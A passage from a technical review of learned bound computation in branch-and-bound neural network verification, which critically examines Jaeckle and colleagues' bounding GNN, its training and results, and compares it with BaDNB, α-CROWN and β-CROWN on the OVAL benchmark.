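Weak duality holds for every real ρ, and the GNN affects a proof only through ρ. The verifier computes q(ρ) itself, using the formulas for the separate blocks. Even a GNN with random parameters would therefore give valid bounds, though they would probably be useless.

A GNN that predicted the bound directly would lack this protection, and a single overestimate could make the verifier discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample.

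The guarantee covers only the learned part of the computation, so the bound can still be wrong if the other numbers that go into q are wrong.

**Intermediate bounds.** The triangles contain every value the network can produce only if l and u are correct. Take the network 0.75 − relu(x), with x between −1 and 1. Its minimum is −0.25, at x = 1, so the property is false. With ρ = 0, the dual bound is 0.75 − u. The correct limit u = 1 gives −0.25, but a wrong limit of 0.5 would give 0.25 and falsely prove the property. The error comes from the limit, not the multipliers, so a learned model cannot simply predict l and u. Jaeckle and colleagues compute them with Wong and Kolter's formula and use the GNN only for the final bound.

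To evaluate q, the verifier must find the true minimum of each block, because a higher value could make the bound too high. For ReLU networks, the closed-form solutions give this minimum exactly.

Rounding errors can also make a computed bound too high. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this can matter in practice. They developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier return wrong results. They concluded that verifiers must model rounding accurately or conservatively, for example by always rounding a lower bound down. Szász and colleagues point out that rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations.

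Rounding errors inside the GNN are harmless because they only change the multipliers slightly, and the changed multipliers are just as valid. Only the final evaluation of q, one backward and one forward pass after all 100 steps, needs careful arithmetic. A verifier could therefore run the GNN in low precision and do the final evaluation in high precision with conservative rounding.

The GNN can output arbitrarily large values, so a badly trained one might overflow and produce the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"). The pseudocode in Jaeckle and colleagues' paper keeps a subproblem if its lower bound is below 0. That comparison is false when the bound is NaN, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would drop the subproblem as if it had verified it. Checking that every bound is finite prevents this.

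### What the argument does not guarantee

A valid bound can still be too loose to discard a subproblem. Plain supergradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps converges to the minimum of the triangle relaxation. Jaeckle and colleagues have no such guarantee for the GNN's directions, and they report that the GNN may diverge on a few subproblems. The harm is limited, because a verifier that keeps the best bound so far never does worse than the bound from the inherited multipliers.

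A verifier that uses only the GNN may also be incomplete. When every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed phase, a linear-programming solver settles it, but 100 GNN steps might end with a negative bound even if the true minimum is positive. The verifier could then be stuck. Jaeckle and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they argue more generally that completeness matters little in practice because every method is incomplete under a short time limit. Calling an exact solver for these subproblems would restore completeness, and this would rarely be necessary if the verifier discards most subproblems long before fixing every ReLU.

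### The architecture can imitate supergradient ascent

Jaeckle and colleagues present their GNN as a generalisation of existing methods. They support this with a proof that hand-chosen parameters make it reproduce supergradient ascent exactly. Jaeckle's thesis gives a simpler proof that needs only two numbers per embedding. Let s = zᴮ − zᴬ be a unit's entry in the supergradient.

1. The first layer of the embedding network reads the fourth feature and outputs (s, −s).
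2. The ReLU turns this into (relu(s), relu(−s)), and the second layer leaves it unchanged.
3. In the forward and backward passes, A₁ and B₁ are identity matrices and the other four matrices are 0. Each unit therefore ignores its neighbours. Both entries are non-negative already, so the ReLUs in these passes have no effect.
4. The output weights are 1 and −1, which gives relu(s) − relu(−s) = s.

For relu(2x) at the start of the example, s is −4. The embedding goes from (−4, 4) to (0, 4), and the output is 0 − 4 = −4. The direction is the supergradient, so with the same step sizes the multipliers move as in supergradient ascent. Each embedding has 32 numbers, and the other 30 can be 0. The proof would also work without the fourth feature, because the first layer could compute the difference from zᴬ and zᴮ. Including it only saves the GNN from learning the subtraction.

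It follows that some setting of the parameters performs at least as well as the same number of plain supergradient steps. But training may not find such a setting, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to reach the best parameters, and Jaeckle and colleagues don't start training from the hand-chosen ones. Even parameters that were best on the training problems could do worse than supergradient ascent on other problems.

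The result also concerns plain supergradient ascent, which is weaker than the baseline in the experiments. The baseline uses Adam, which scales each step using running averages of past supergradients and their squares. The GNN computes its embeddings afresh from the four features at every step, so it cannot store those averages and cannot reproduce Adam in general. The baseline also takes 500 steps, while the GNN takes only 100. A GNN that only imitated plain supergradient ascent would probably do worse than the baseline, so any advantage has to come from the parts that the proof sets to 0.

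### The training objective

Like the multiplier network from 2018, the bounding GNN learns without examples of good multipliers. Training adjusts its parameters directly to raise q(ρ), with the supergradient serving as the derivative with respect to ρ.

Since the verifier runs the GNN 100 times per subproblem, the training objective covers all 100 steps. For one subproblem, the loss is

−(γ q(ρ¹) + γ² q(ρ²) + … + γ¹⁰⁰ q(ρ¹⁰⁰)), if q(ρ¹⁰⁰) < q_sup + κ, and 0 otherwise.

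Here ρᵗ is the set of multipliers after step t, γ is a number between 0 and 1, q_sup is the bound from supergradient ascent on the same subproblem, and κ is a small positive constant. Minimising the loss raises the bounds. A small γ favours fast progress in the first few steps, while a γ close to 1 puts more weight on the final bound. Jaeckle and colleagues chose 0.99, which gives the last step about 37% of the first step's weight and the first 38 steps half of the total weight.

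The condition involving q_sup stops a few subproblems from dominating the training. Without it, the GNN could reduce the loss by raising bounds that were already large and positive, which would not help the verifier. Jaeckle and colleagues call it a clamp on the loss, but in the formula it works as a switch. Once the GNN's final bound exceeds the supergradient bound by κ, the subproblem no longer affects the parameters.

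This cap can stop rewarding improvement too early. A verifier discards a subproblem once its bound reaches 0, so 0 would be the natural cap. Suppose supergradient ascent reaches only −0.3 on a subproblem whose best possible bound is 0.1. Training stops rewarding the GNN just above −0.3, although raising the bound to 0 would let the verifier discard the subproblem.

The choice makes sense if the aim is to match the baseline in less time. Jaeckle and colleagues reason that the GNN only needs to equal the supergradient bounds, because it is faster, taking 100 steps instead of 500. This holds only if a GNN step takes less than five times as long as a supergradient step. They acknowledge that a GNN step takes longer but don't give the ratio.

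### Rebuilding the training set

The GNN's bounds determine which subproblems the verifier discards and which it splits, and so which subproblems the GNN receives next. The GNN also computes the multipliers that those subproblems inherit. A training set collected with another bounding method therefore doesn't quite match the inputs the GNN receives in use.

Jaeckle and colleagues dealt with this by training in rounds:

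1. They ran complete branch-and-bound on the training properties with supergradient ascent and recorded the intermediate bounds and the parent's multipliers for every subproblem.
2. They trained a first GNN on a sample of these subproblems.
3. They ran branch-and-bound on the same properties again, this time with the GNN computing the bounds, and added the new subproblems to the set.
4. They continued training the same GNN on the larger set, then repeated steps 3 and 4.

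Jaeckle and colleagues trained on 100 easy properties on Base, taken from the set used for the branching GNN. In each round, they drew 10,000 subproblems from different stages of the search, with the same number from each property, and trained for 50 passes over the sample. They used Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.01, which they divided by ten whenever the loss failed to improve for two passes in a row.

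The paper describes three rounds in all. The thesis also refers to three rounds, but one sentence mentions repeating the process "three more times". Three rounds amount to 1.5 million training examples, counting repeats, and 150 million GNN steps. Training took 72 hours, including data generation.

The rebuilding only partly solves the mismatch. The final GNN still differs from the one that produced the last set of subproblems, although the difference is probably small by the third round. All the training subproblems also come from easy properties on one network, so few are from deep in a very large search tree. Jaeckle and colleagues argue that the 72 hours are needed only once and are worthwhile if users verify many properties.

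### The fallback to supergradient ascent

The GNN may fail on some subproblems, so Jaeckle and colleagues added a check. After the 100 steps, the verifier compares the new bound with the parent's. If the improvement is below a fixed threshold, the verifier puts the subproblem on a second list and bounds it with supergradient ascent instead. The threshold was 0.05 on Base and 0.1 on the two larger networks. If the GNN does badly on one subproblem, it is likely to do badly on the subproblems below it, so the verifier uses supergradient ascent for those too.

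The GNN's bound is valid whether or not it passes the check, so the fallback affects running time but not soundness. The verifier takes longer on each subproblem that fails the check, because it runs both methods. But without the fallback, a few subproblems with loose bounds could lead to many more, as bad splits can with the branching GNN.

The check does not distinguish a poor bound from a poor split. Some splits hardly raise the minimum of the relaxation, so even an exact solver would fail the test. The verifier would stop using the GNN for that whole part of the tree, even if the GNN's bound was good. The threshold is also absolute, although the improvement a subproblem needs depends on its parent's bound. An improvement of 0.05 is more than enough if the parent's bound was −0.02 but only a small step if it was −5.

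Jaeckle and colleagues report how often the fallback took over for the branching GNN, but they do not report this for the bounding GNN. Their results therefore combine learned and conventional bounds in unknown proportions, and performance on the hardest properties may be partly due to supergradient ascent.

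## 2021: how fast the learned bounds were, and how they did on unseen networks

Jaeckle and colleagues tested the bounding GNN on the whole OVAL benchmark. They had trained it only on Base, and Jaeckle's thesis adds that the benchmark uses different images from the training set. Each verifier had one hour per property. The comparison included:

- BaBSR with Gurobi, on one processor core
- MIPplanet, the mixed-integer verifier, also on one core
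- the branching GNN with Gurobi
- BaBSR with 500 steps of supergradient ascent per subproblem, on a GPU and four cores
- BaBSR with the bounding GNN, on the same hardware
- a combined verifier, which uses the bounding GNN for the bounds and a branching GNN for the splits

Jaeckle and colleagues trained a new branching GNN for the combined verifier, with the bounding GNN supplying the lower bounds instead of Gurobi. The table shows the average time, with each timeout counted as 3,600 seconds, and the timeout rate.

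| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 2,037 s, 36.4% | 3,109 s, 79.4% | 2,997 s, 73.6% |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,588 s, 10.6% | 2,918 s, 51.1% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| Branching GNN with Gurobi | 753 s, 5.8% | 1,818 s, 21.3% | 1,967 s, 20.8% |
| BaBSR with supergradient ascent | 277 s, 4.5% | 624 s, 12.9% | 242 s, 4.0% |
| BaBSR with the bounding GNN | 220 s, 2.9% | 514 s, 10.2% | 215 s, 2.8% |
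| Both GNNs | 131 s, 1.5% | 269 s, 5.0% | 76 s, 0.4% |

The bounding GNN was 6 to 14 times as fast as BaBSR with Gurobi, and the combined verifier was 11 to 40 times as fast. Most of that speed-up did not come from learning. The next table splits the speed-up into three steps and gives the factor by which each reduced the average time.

| Change | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi to supergradient ascent on a GPU | 5.7 | 4.7 | 12.4 |
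| Supergradient ascent to the bounding GNN | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| BaBSR's splits to the branching GNN's | 1.68 | 1.91 | 2.82 |

Hardware also accounts for part of the first step. On about 100 of these properties per network, Gurobi with one core averaged 2,367 seconds on Base, 2,860 on Wide and 2,750 on Deep. In De Palma and colleagues' runs on nearly the same properties, Gurobi with six cores took 57% as long on Base, 43% on Wide and 28% on Deep.

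Jaeckle and colleagues write that the bounding GNN reduced both the time and the number of subproblems by over 20% compared with supergradient ascent. This is true on Base, where the time fell by 21% and the number of subproblems by 26%. On Wide, the time fell by 18% and the number of subproblems by 41%. On Deep, the time fell by 11% and the number of subproblems by 16%.

### Medians and geometric means

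A few timeouts can dominate an average. On Base, supergradient ascent timed out on 4.5% of properties, which contribute 162 seconds of its 277-second average. Jaeckle and colleagues therefore also report medians and geometric means. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, so halving the time on a ten-second property lowers it as much as halving the time on a thousand-second one.

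| Statistic | Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Supergradient ascent | 71 s | 95 s | 63 s |
| Median | Bounding GNN | 64 s | 92 s | 55 s |
| Median | Both GNNs | 54 s | 73 s | 46 s |
| Geometric mean | Supergradient ascent | 93 s | 164 s | 90 s |
| Geometric mean | Bounding GNN | 70 s | 130 s | 66 s |
| Geometric mean | Both GNNs | 55 s | 81 s | 47 s |

For Gurobi, the median on Wide and Deep was simply the time limit.

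The bounding GNN reduced the median running time by 9% on Base, 3% on Wide and 12% on Deep, but the geometric mean by 21% to 27%. So it helped more on some properties that were easier or harder than the median one. Very quick properties are probably among them. When a property needs only a few subproblems, the GPU batches are nearly empty and the running time depends mostly on the number of steps, so 100 GNN steps could easily take less time than 500 supergradient steps.

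### Tighter bounds, but more time on each

The GNN's gain seems to have come from computing tighter bounds, not from computing them faster. On Base, dividing average time by average number of subproblems gives 0.034 seconds per subproblem for the GNN and 0.032 for supergradient ascent.

This division is misleading because the two averages cover different properties. The average time counts each property that timed out as an hour, while the average number of subproblems apparently leaves these properties out. The paper's separate subproblem averages for the easy, medium and hard Base properties are consistent with the overall average only if each method's own timeouts are excluded. Supergradient ascent timed out more often, so the mismatch inflates its time per subproblem more than the GNN's.

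The next table gives a fairer estimate by removing the timeouts from the average time too, assuming that the averages for Wide and Deep follow the same rule.

| | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subproblems, supergradient ascent | 8,654 | 8,886 | 3,314 |
| Subproblems, bounding GNN | 6,427 | 5,274 | 2,784 |
| Time per subproblem, supergradient ascent | 0.014 s | 0.021 s | 0.031 s |
| Time per subproblem, bounding GNN | 0.018 s | 0.031 s | 0.042 s |

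By this estimate the GNN took 31% to 48% longer on each subproblem. The results on the 773 medium properties on Base show the same pattern and need no correction, because neither method timed out on them. The GNN needed 22% fewer subproblems on average than supergradient ascent (4,108 against 5,293), but it took 0.019 seconds for each instead of 0.016, so the average time fell only from 83 to 79 seconds.

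The whole gain therefore came from tighter bounds, and the GNN's longer running time offset much of it. Jaeckle and colleagues had expected the reverse when they designed the training objective, which was meant to make the GNN match the supergradient bounds in less time.

The extra time could come from the GNN's heavier computation or from the fallback, which also runs supergradient ascent on an unknown share of the subproblems. Batch size also affects the comparison, and the paper reports it inconsistently. According to the main text, the GNN processed 200 subproblems at a time, while supergradient ascent used the largest batches that fit in memory (1,600 on Base, 350 on Wide and 900 on Deep). According to the appendix, both methods used batches of 300 in all experiments. Jaeckle's thesis repeats both statements. If the main text is right, the baseline had the more efficient configuration,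 and the GNN had its advantage despite smaller batches. If the appendix is right, supergradient ascent may have left part of the GPU idle on Base, and larger batches might have removed some of the 21% gap.

The two batch sizes may belong to different experiments, because the paper contains two sets of results for some methods. Supergradient ascent averaged 277 seconds on Base in the main text, but the appendix figures give an average of about 293. The combined verifier's average likewise rises from 131 to about 143 seconds. On the easy and medium properties, supergradient ascent visited almost the same number of subproblems both times, so its times differ there because it ran at different speeds. Its two results on the medium properties differ by 5 seconds, while the GNN differs from the better of them by only 4. The paper has only one set of results for the bounding GNN, so we can't tell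 how much its times vary.

### What the second GNN added

Adding the branching GNN to the bounding GNN reduced the number of subproblems by a further 42% on Base, 43% on Wide and 51% on Deep, and the average time by 40%, 48% and 65%. Each reduction was larger than the one the bounding GNN had made over supergradient ascent.

Jaeckle and colleagues tested the branching GNN with bounds from Gurobi and from the bounding GNN, but not with bounds from supergradient ascent, so we can't tell how much of the combined verifier's speed depended on learned bounds.

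De Palma and colleagues' test of the branching GNN with proximal bounds, which involve no learning, is a rough substitute. Jaeckle and colleagues report results for the combined verifier on nearly the same properties:

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching GNN with proximal bounds | 634 s, 14% | 275 s, 6% | 88 s, 1% |
| Branching GNN with the bounding GNN | 480 s, 8% | 317 s, 6% | 91 s, 0% |

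With learned bounds, the verifier was 24% faster on Base, the network that supplied the training data, but 15% slower on Wide and about equally fast on Deep. The two verifiers also differed in their code, some of their intermediate bounds and possibly their GPUs, so gaps of this size on Wide and Deep are weak evidence about the effect of learned bounds. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that learned bounds made the combined verifier faster on networks the GNN had not seen.

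### Harder properties and other perturbation sizes

The bounding GNN learned only from easy Base properties, so the benchmark's medium and hard ones test whether it copes with larger search trees.

| Verifier | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supergradient ascent | 57 s, 0.2% | 83 s, 0% | 873 s, 17.4% |
| Bounding GNN | 47 s, 0% | 79 s, 0% | 666 s, 11.5% |
| Both GNNs | 37 s, 0.2% | 58 s, 0% | 367 s, 5.6% |

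The GNN reduced the number of subproblems by more on harder properties, with reductions of 13% on easy properties, 22% on medium ones and 32% on hard ones. The 32% figure is probably an underestimate, because the GNN's average includes difficult properties on which supergradient ascent timed out. The GNN reduced the time by 19% on easy properties, 5% on medium ones and 24% on hard ones.

This result is the paper's most convincing evidence of generalisation. Training on easy properties takes far less time, and help with verification is most useful on hard ones. However, the fallback to supergradient ascent may partly explain the result.

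Jaeckle and colleagues also tested 100 Base properties with the same ε for every image, set to 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25. The combined verifier solved more properties than supergradient ascent at all four values. They conclude that the method generalises to perturbation sizes different from those in training.

The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The ε values that De Palma and colleagues list for their selection of Base properties range from 0.061 to 0.253, and all four fixed values lie inside that range. The GNN's training properties came from a similar search for the largest provable ε, so they probably covered much of the same range. The experiment does show that the gain doesn't depend on choosing ε separately for each image. But it used both GNNs at once, so it gives little evidence about the learned bounds alone.

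### Two larger networks

Jaeckle and colleagues ran the same GNN on the Wide and Deep networks without further training. It beat supergradient ascent on both in average, median and geometric mean time, and in timeout rate. They report changing only the fallback threshold, which they raised for these two networks.

The GNN reduced the number of subproblems by 26% on Base, 41% on Wide and 16% on Deep. It thus seems to have generalised better to wider layers than to additional layers. This would fit its design, which averages over each unit's neighbours. But one wide network and one deep one are too few to establish a pattern.

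Both networks are also similar to Base, with the same dataset, training method and layer types and only about twice as many ReLUs. The experiments don't cover a different dataset, an ordinarily trained network or a network with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. There is reason to doubt that the bounding GNN would handle all of these, since Lu and Kumar's branching GNN had already failed to transfer from CIFAR-10 to MNIST. Changing the dataset alters the weights, the input size and the typical limits of the ReLUs, which all affect the bounding GNN's features or messages.

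The networks are also small. The two larger classifiers in De Palma and colleagues' experiments came from a different robust training method, so running the bounding GNN on them would have tested how it handled both larger networks and a different training method.

### Whether the training pays for itself

Jaeckle and colleagues argue that the bounding GNN's 72 hours of training are worthwhile for users who verify many properties, but they don't calculate how many properties that would take.

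The natural comparison is supergradient ascent, which needs no training and runs on the same hardware. Dividing the GNN's 72 hours of training (259,200 seconds) by the average number of seconds it saves per property gives the number of properties needed to make up for the training time.

| Network | Saving per property | Properties needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 58 s | 4,500 |
| Wide | 111 s | 2,300 |
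| Deep | 27 s | 9,500 |

The whole benchmark has 2,216 properties. Over all of them, the bounding GNN saved about 38 hours, roughly half of its training time.

The combined verifier does better, saving about 109 hours over the same properties compared with supergradient ascent. Its training took longer because it also needs a branching GNN. Jaeckle and colleagues don't report how long the new branching GNN took to train, but if it took roughly 30 hours, as they report for the original, training both GNNs took about 102 hours. The time saved on this benchmark would then roughly equal the training time.

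These figures understate the benefit in one respect, because a property that times out counts as one hour even though supergradient ascent might need many hours to solve it. The bounding GNN solved 26 more Base properties than supergradient ascent within the limit, and someone who needs those answers might value them more than the time. However, the calculation assumes that the GNN never needs retraining. A user with a different kind of network might have to spend the 72 hours again, and generating data on a larger network would take longer.

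### ERAN and BaDNB

Jaeckle and colleagues also compared their verifiers with ERAN on about 100 properties per network, which the 2020 verification competition had selected from the OVAL benchmark. The properties selected for Base are much harder than the benchmark as a whole, and supergradient ascent timed out on 21% of them.

The table combines the results of the bounding GNN paper with those for BaDNB, a verifier that De Palma and colleagues built without any learning. The BaDNB paper appeared in April 2021, three months earlier, and uses the same time limit and nearly the same properties.

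| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 806 s, 5% | 635 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |
| Supergradient ascent, 500 steps | 922 s, 21% | 744 s, 13% | 349 s, 5% |
| Supergradient ascent, 160 steps (BaDNB paper) | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Bounding GNN | 758 s, 17% | 600 s, 10% | 285 s, 4% |
| Both GNNs | 480 s, 8% | 317 s, 6% | 91 s, 0% |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |

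The combined verifier took 40% less time than ERAN on Base, 50% less on Wide and 83% less on Deep, but it left 8% of the Base properties undecided, compared with 5% for ERAN. The bounding GNN alone was only slightly faster than ERAN on Base and Wide, and it timed out more often on all three networks, most clearly on Base. ERAN was slow on typical properties but solved more of the hardest ones.

The ERAN figures for Base and Deep are identical to those in the BaDNB paper, which took them from the competition. ERAN ran there on 14 processor cores without a GPU, so the difference in average time is partly due to hardware.

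The two rows for supergradient ascent show how much the comparison depends on the baseline. De Palma and colleagues took 160 steps per subproblem instead of 500 and got better times on all three networks. Their version was nearly as fast as the bounding GNN on Base, 6% faster on Wide and 20% faster on Deep. Jaeckle and colleagues had tuned the number of steps on a validation set, so their weaker baseline wasn't the result of carelessness. But the advantage they had measured disappeared against a baseline with different code, different settings and possibly a different GPU.

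BaDNB was 1.6 times as fast as the combined verifier on Base, 1.9 times as fast on Wide and 8.6 times as fast on Deep, and its timeout rate was no higher on any of them. Different GPUs might explain the gap on Base, but could hardly explain the one on Deep. Most of BaDNB's advantage probably came from its other components, such as its splitting rule and computing intermediate bounds only once. A verifier could combine those with learned bounds, but neither paper tested this.

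Jaeckle and colleagues cite the BaDNB paper for its treatment of other activation functions, and Kumar co-wrote both papers. Yet they left BaDNB out of their experiments while describing their method as better than the state of the art. BaDNB needs no training and is already faster on these properties, so the learned method never makes up its training time against it.

### The thesis a year later

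A chapter of Jaeckle's 2022 thesis covers the bounding GNN. It reports the same times and timeout rates as the paper, without the subproblem counts, medians and geometric means. It adds no networks or competing verifiers, but it gives more precise gains on the larger networks (18% on Wide and 11% on Deep) and breaks down the comparison with ERAN by network.

Some of the paper's percentages for Base don't match its table. The text gives a saving of over 15% compared with supergradient ascent on medium properties, but the times in the table are 83 and 79 seconds, a saving of 5%. On hard properties, the text mentions only "a small performance increase", but the table shows a saving of 24%. The percentages may come from an earlier set of results.

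The thesis suggests several extensions, including using newer GNN designs and tighter relaxations, studying how intermediate bounds affect the GNN, and combining the GNN with other branch-and-bound verifiers.

Neither the paper nor the thesis compares the learned bounds with the bound-propagation verifiers of 2020 and 2021, which adjust the slopes in CROWN's formula separately for each subproblem. The thesis cites the report on the 2021 verification competition, but the only outside verifier in its experiments is ERAN, with results from 2020.

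## 2020 to 2021: bound propagation optimised afresh for each subproblem

Another group of researchers worked on the same bottleneck without training. Their verifiers use 10 or 20 gradient steps to tune a limited set of numbers separately for each subproblem. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now known as α-CROWN, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended it to β-CROWN. The two papers appeared eight and four months before the bounding GNN paper.

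### How CROWN passes inequalities backward

Both methods build on CROWN, which dates from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN starts at the output and works back towards the input, keeping a linear lower bound on f at every stage:

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace the output of each unstable ReLU with a line in its input z. If its coefficient in the sum is positive, use the lower line αz, with α between 0 and 1. If the coefficient is negative, use the triangle's upper edge, u(z − l)/(u − l). Stable ReLUs are already linear.
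3. Substitute the previous layer's weights and biases for z, which gives a weighted sum of that layer's ReLU outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network input x remains.

The result is an inequality f(x) ≥ pᵀx + c that holds for every x in C. If C is a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

pᵀx₀ − ε(|p₁| + |p₂| + …) + c,

so the verifier needs no solver. It can compute intermediate bounds in the same way, by treating each hidden unit as if it were the output.

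In the example f(x) = relu(2x) − relu(x) + 0.25, with x between −1 and 1, relu(2x) has a positive coefficient and relu(x) a negative one. CROWN therefore replaces them with 2αx and (x + 1)/2, which gives

f(x) ≥ (2α − 0.5)x − 0.25.

The minimum over [−1, 1] is −0.75 at α = 0, −0.25 at α = 0.25 and −1.75 at α = 1. CROWN's fixed rule selects α = 1.

### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can adjust α to improve the bound, which Xu and colleagues do by gradient ascent. At α = 1 in the example, the minimum is at x = −1, where the right-hand side equals 0.25 − 2α. Its derivative with respect to α is −2, so a gradient step lowers α. At α = 0, the minimum is at x = 1, where the right-hand side equals 2α − 0.75, so a gradient step raises α. Steps from either side move α towards 0.25. If a step takes a slope below 0 or above 1, the verifier resets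 it to 0 or 1 respectively.

Before any splits, and with fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation, because Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes correspond to dual variables. There are also fewer slopes to optimise than multipliers ρ in Lagrangian decomposition. On Base, ρ has 3,172 entries, one per hidden unit, while only the roughly 1,300 unstable ReLUs can have an adjustable slope. The slopes' restricted range also limits how loose the bound can be. In the example, no slope gives a bound below −1.75, whereas the multipliers ρ = (1, 1) gave −5.75.

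Tuning the slopes can give a tighter bound than a linear-programming solver, because the slopes in earlier layers also affect the intermediate bounds l and u. A linear program needs fixed values for l and u, since treating them as variables would make it non-linear. Gradient ascent can tighten them along with the final bound, which shrinks the triangles. The convex relaxation barrier still holds, because it compares methods that use the same intermediate bounds. A linear program built from the tightened intermediate bounds would be at least as tight, and it was slightly tighter in one example that Xu and colleagues plot.

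Their verifier takes up to 100 gradient steps for the original problem and 10 for each subproblem, ending early if the bound becomes positive or stops improving. They tested it on the OVAL benchmark with BaBSR's splits, one processor core and a GTX 1080 Ti GPU. The table gives average times in seconds and shows the effect of tuning separately from that of bounding many subproblems at once.

| Bounding method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
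|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| CROWN without tuning, in batches | 587 | 1,470 | 3,013 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| α-CROWN, no batches | 94 | 361 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| α-CROWN, in batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Without tuning, CROWN was slower than Gurobi on every group of properties, even on a GPU. Tuning alone made the verifier 2 to 10 times as fast as Gurobi, and batching made it another 2 to 9 times faster. The proximal method on Lagrangian decomposition took about as long as α-CROWN on the hard Base properties (628 seconds), but was slower on Wide (511 seconds) and Deep (230 seconds).

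### What α-CROWN loses after a split

When a verifier splits a ReLU, α-CROWN replaces the ReLU with the exact line for its phase but forgets the constraint that defines the phase. It still minimises over the whole input region. Suppose that the verifier splits relu(2x) in the example and considers the half where 2x ≥ 0. The inequality becomes

f(x) ≥ 2x − (x + 1)/2 + 0.25 = 1.5x − 0.25,

whose minimum over [−1, 1] is −1.75. This is worse than the bound of −0.25 before the split, because the minimum is at x = −1, which the split has just excluded.

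The missing constraints also make the search incomplete. Xu and colleagues prove this with the network relu(x) − relu(x), whose output is always 0. If the verifier makes the first ReLU inactive and the second active, the remaining function is −x, which has a minimum of −1 over [−1, 1]. Both ReLUs are now fixed, so the verifier has no further splits or slopes with which to improve this bound, and it cannot discard the subproblem. Their verifier therefore calls a linear-programming solver once the list of open subproblems exceeds 12,000.

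### β-CROWN: multipliers for the splits

Wang and colleagues restore the constraints by weak duality, giving each split a multiplier β ≥ 0. The verifier subtracts βz from the lower bound on f in the half with z ≥ 0 and adds βz in the half with z ≤ 0. This term is never positive for inputs that belong to the subproblem, so the minimum remains a valid lower bound. The term raises the values of inputs on the wrong side of the split, so they are less likely to determine the minimum.

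Take the half with x ≥ 0 after a split on relu(x), and keep α fixed at 1 for relu(2x). The inequality is

f(x) ≥ 2x − x − βx + 0.25 = (1 − β)x + 0.25.

Increasing β from 0 to 1 cancels the x terms and raises the bound from −0.75 to 0.25, which proves the property for this half. Setting α to 0.5 would have had the same effect here, but after the split on relu(2x) above, there is no slope left to tune. In that case, the multiplier gives f(x) ≥ (1.5 − 2β)x − 0.25, and β = 0.75 raises the bound from −1.75 to −0.25, which is also the minimum of the triangle relaxation in that half.

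Wang and colleagues proved in general that, with fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β together give the minimum of the triangle relaxation including the split constraints, which is the value BaBSR obtained from Gurobi. The backward pass hardly changes, because it only adds one term at each split ReLU.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect contradictory splits. Suppose two splits require x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0. With the same β for both, the added terms are β(0.5 − x) + βx = 0.5β, which grows without limit as β increases. The bound eventually rises above 0, so the verifier discards the empty subproblem without calling a solver. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN is complete, provided the ascent converges once every ReLU has a fixed phase.

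They tune the intermediate bounds too, but only once, for the original problem. After a split, the verifier updates only the bounds of the split ReLU, much as De Palma and colleagues do in BaDNB. Tuning the intermediate bounds at the start reduced the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 on Wide. On Deep, where the properties are easy, it raised the time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds.

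### Results beside the learned bounds

Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties on each of Base, Wide and Deep, almost the same properties as in Jaeckle and colleagues' comparison with ERAN. Both tests had a limit of one hour per property. The two papers' times for BaBSR with Gurobi differ by at most a second on Base and Deep and by about 11 seconds on Wide. The table shows the average time, the timeout rate and, in the last column, the rule for choosing splits.

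| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding GNN | 758 s, 17% | 600 s, 10% | 285 s, 4% | BaBSR |
| α-CROWN | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% | BaBSR |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% | BaBSR |
| Both GNNs | 480 s, 8% | 317 s, 6.1% | 91 s, 0% | Branching GNN |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% | FSB |
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% | FSB |

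The closest comparison of bounding methods is between the first three rows, which share a splitting rule. α-CROWN was slightly faster than the bounding GNN on Base, with the same timeout rate, and clearly faster on Deep. β-CROWN was 3.4 times as fast as the bounding GNN on Base, 5 times as fast on Wide and 47 times as fast on Deep. Some of β-CROWN's speed advantage may come from its intermediate bounds.

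With FSB's splits, β-CROWN took about a quarter of the combined GNN verifier's time on Base and Wide and a sixteenth on Deep. These ratios understate the difference on properties both verifiers could solve, because the averages include timeouts. Three one-hour timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds β-CROWN averaged on Base. Assuming each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, the average times for the properties each verifier solved are as follows.

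| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both GNNs, on a GPU | 209 s | 104 s | 91 s |
| β-CROWN with FSB, on one processor core | 110 s | 35 s | 47 s |
| β-CROWN with FSB, on a GPU | 10.5 s | 6.4 s | 5.7 s |

On a GPU, β-CROWN was 16 to 20 times as fast by this measure. It also solved more properties, probably including harder ones, so the comparison, if anything, favours the GNNs.

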